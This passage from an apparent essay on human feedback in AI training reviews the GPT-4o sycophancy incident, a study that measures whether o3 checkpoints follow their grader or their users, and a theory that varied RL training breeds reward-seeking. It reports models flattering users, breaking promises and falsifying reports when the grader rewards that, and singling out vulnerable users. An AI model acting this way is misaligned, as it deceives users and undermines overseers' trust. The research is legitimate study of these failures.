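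The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down, along with changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

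Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. By Sunday, after two days of watching how people used it, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

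The OpenAI case provides evidence from real users, which the simulations lacked. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of feedback from clicks. There is no sign that the model singled out vulnerable people, and some users presumably recognized the flattery and enjoyed it anyway.

The testers' unease slightly supports the case for richer feedback. Clicks and side-by-side choices showed approval overall, while a vague remark in words contained the warning. But someone still had to interpret that remark, because the testers were partly worried about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

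### Whether a model follows the user or the grader

Successful manipulation produces satisfied users, but a related problem leaves no evidence during training. A model could write good letters because it has learned what people want, or because it has learned what its *grader* (the process that scores its answers) rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want.

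Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believes each of them prefers. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The first copy will use single quotation marks more often than the second if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows users.

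Documents about the grader alone wouldn't have been enough, because a model that learned only that the grader likes single quotation marks might assume that users like them too and use them for that reason. Stating the preferences in the prompt wouldn't have worked well either, because capable models may recognise a test and choose the answer that looks good. Højmark and colleagues show one model reasoning that it should side with users because graders will reward that.

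If R is the share of answers with a given feature, the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader wants it, users don't}} - \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{users want it, grader doesn't}}$$

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure from flattening out when a feature is already in nearly every answer or almost none.

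To check the method, the team trained models to please a known party and then tested whether Δ identified that party. It usually did, with the exception of a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU laws. The models' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't just becoming more responsive to everything they read. The trend was strong on some tests and uncertain on others.

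In one experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
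| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would score well. A developer who saw only that result might conclude that the model valued honesty.

The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. It would be useful to know which difference in the two models' training explains the different results.

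Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the richness of feedback, and the grader in their documents was an automatic code scorer. But their result shows a limit on what richer feedback can do. Suppose the woman tells two assistants "Don't hurry the bereaved", and one learns something about grief while the other learns something about what its grader dislikes. The sentence is equally informative for both, and both will write better letters. Richer feedback helps the second assistant please its grader more precisely, but doesn't give it any reason to care about Ruth when it thinks nobody is grading.

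### Why varied training could make this worse

The experiments with robots in different rooms showed that feedback from many situations narrows down what a person wants better than feedback from one. However, *Physics of RL*, a post on reinforcement learning theory, proposes that more varied training also makes reward-seeking more likely, meaning that the model habitually reasons about how to earn reward and acts on that reasoning.

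If an assistant's 10,000 training attempts are all condolence letters, it gets 10,000 chances to become good at writing them. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, it gets only 100 chances at each. Either way, it gets 10,000 chances to practice working out what the grader wants.

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified model of this process. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the higher-scoring kind becomes more common. In this model, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even when it starts out very rare. This result depends mainly on assuming that thinking about the grader improves scores on average and that the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that skills learned in attempts without reward reasoning don't improve attempts with it, which the post describes as probably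 unrealistic. The post presents its conclusion as a hypothesis to test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test it.

Other habits besides reward-seeking carry over between tasks. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* gives arithmetic as an example, and working out what the *person* wants would be another. Training on varied tasks should favour that habit too. But following the grader scores higher on tasks where the grader and the person disagree, and no lower on the rest. So variety is probably safest when the feedback is hard to manipulate.

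### Two effects of richer feedback

A written reason can be harder to fake than a click. In the booking task, a thumbs up for a lie looks the same as a thumbs up for a real ticket. If the user had to write a comment, she might write "Thanks for getting me on the 9 a.m. flight." A developer could compare that with the booking record and find no booking. The comment is useful because it shows what the user falsely believes, but only if somebody checks it.

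Comments help much less against the subtler tactic. A traveller whom the model has talked out of a trip might write "Good point about the weather, I'll go in spring." She means it, but she can't mention the failed booking because she never saw it. Asking for more detail about an experience doesn't correct a mistaken impression of it. Similarly, the woman who was told her letter was beautiful could explain at length how encouraging the assistant had been and still be mistaken about the letter.

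The other effect is that rich signals reveal the person as well as the fault. Take the invented approval rates from before, under which encouraging a harmful urge earns more approval than sound advice once the chance that the user is vulnerable passes 50%. Before the model knows anything about the user, that chance is 2%. Suppose half of the vulnerable users write something like "I always feel better when you agree with me", and only 1% of the others do. After one such comment, the chance is

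$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.51$$

A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 98%. Two sentences are enough to identify one user in fifty, and both could be ordinary feedback. A camera that records which phrases make her smile could supply such clues continuously, without her writing anything.

To target a person's weaknesses, a model needs information about that person when it answers. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share, whereas users reveal their own weaknesses as they chat. In the targeting experiment, the feedback was minimal, just a thumbs up or down, but the model still identified vulnerable users from the descriptions in their conversations.

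A developer could therefore collect detailed comments and still limit the danger by training one shared model on them, without attaching a profile of each writer, but that model would not adapt to individual tastes. Methods that give the model a profile of each user, or train a separate copy for each, do adapt, but they bring back the risk. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of personalisation to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, which in this case would be the user.

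None of these studies gave a model the same task with different kinds of human feedback, so they can't show which effect is larger. The nearest comparison is between the filters that labelled harm as yes or no and the one that scored it from 1 to 5. The finer scale had some advantages but wasn't clearly better overall, and the labels came from a language model acting as a safeguard rather than from people. A better test would rerun the booking task with one group of users giving feedback by clicking and another by writing comments, then count the lies and the discouraged travellers separately. Comments would probably reduce the lies if the developers checked them against the booking records, but it is harder to see why they would help the discouraged travellers.

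### Asking for the judgment later

Many tricks work only because the person judges too soon. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes a statement the company made four days after the GPT-4o release. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One response is to ask people to judge after they know how things turned out.

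In the booking task, suppose users who are asked for feedback immediately approve of a false confirmation 90% of the time and an honest report of the error 20% of the time. Training will favour the lie. If the developer asks on the day of travel instead, users might approve of the lie 1% of the time and the honest report 60% of the time, since those told about the error had time to book elsewhere. Training would then favour honesty because the later feedback is more accurate, even though it is still a single click and therefore no richer.

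Feedback has to be collected late enough for the harm to show. In the smoking scenario, users smoked, enjoyed it and gave later answers higher ratings as a result. Those ratings came after the pleasure but before the harm, and it might take twenty years before a smoker could judge the advice fairly.

Some consequences never become visible. The traveller who stayed at home because of the weather would still be grateful on the day of travel. Asking her later would help only if she were also told that the booking had failed before the assistant mentioned the weather. Showing users a record of what the assistant did, including its failed attempts, would make both early and late judgments more reliable, at least for people who read it.

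Delay also makes feedback scarcer and harder to attribute, because fewer people will answer a question about last month's conversation, and those who do may not remember which advice they followed. Training on delayed feedback can also reward a model for influencing the person before she gives her judgment. This happens when the model is rewarded for everything it does up to that point, rather than only for the old answer she is judging with hindsight. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found it too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two steps. They expect manipulation over long periods to become more effective as training methods improve.

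The best time to ask about the condolence letter might be a month later, when the woman has seen Ruth again. By then she would know whether the letter had led to a conversation or discouraged one. Even so, Ruth may have thanked her only out of politeness.
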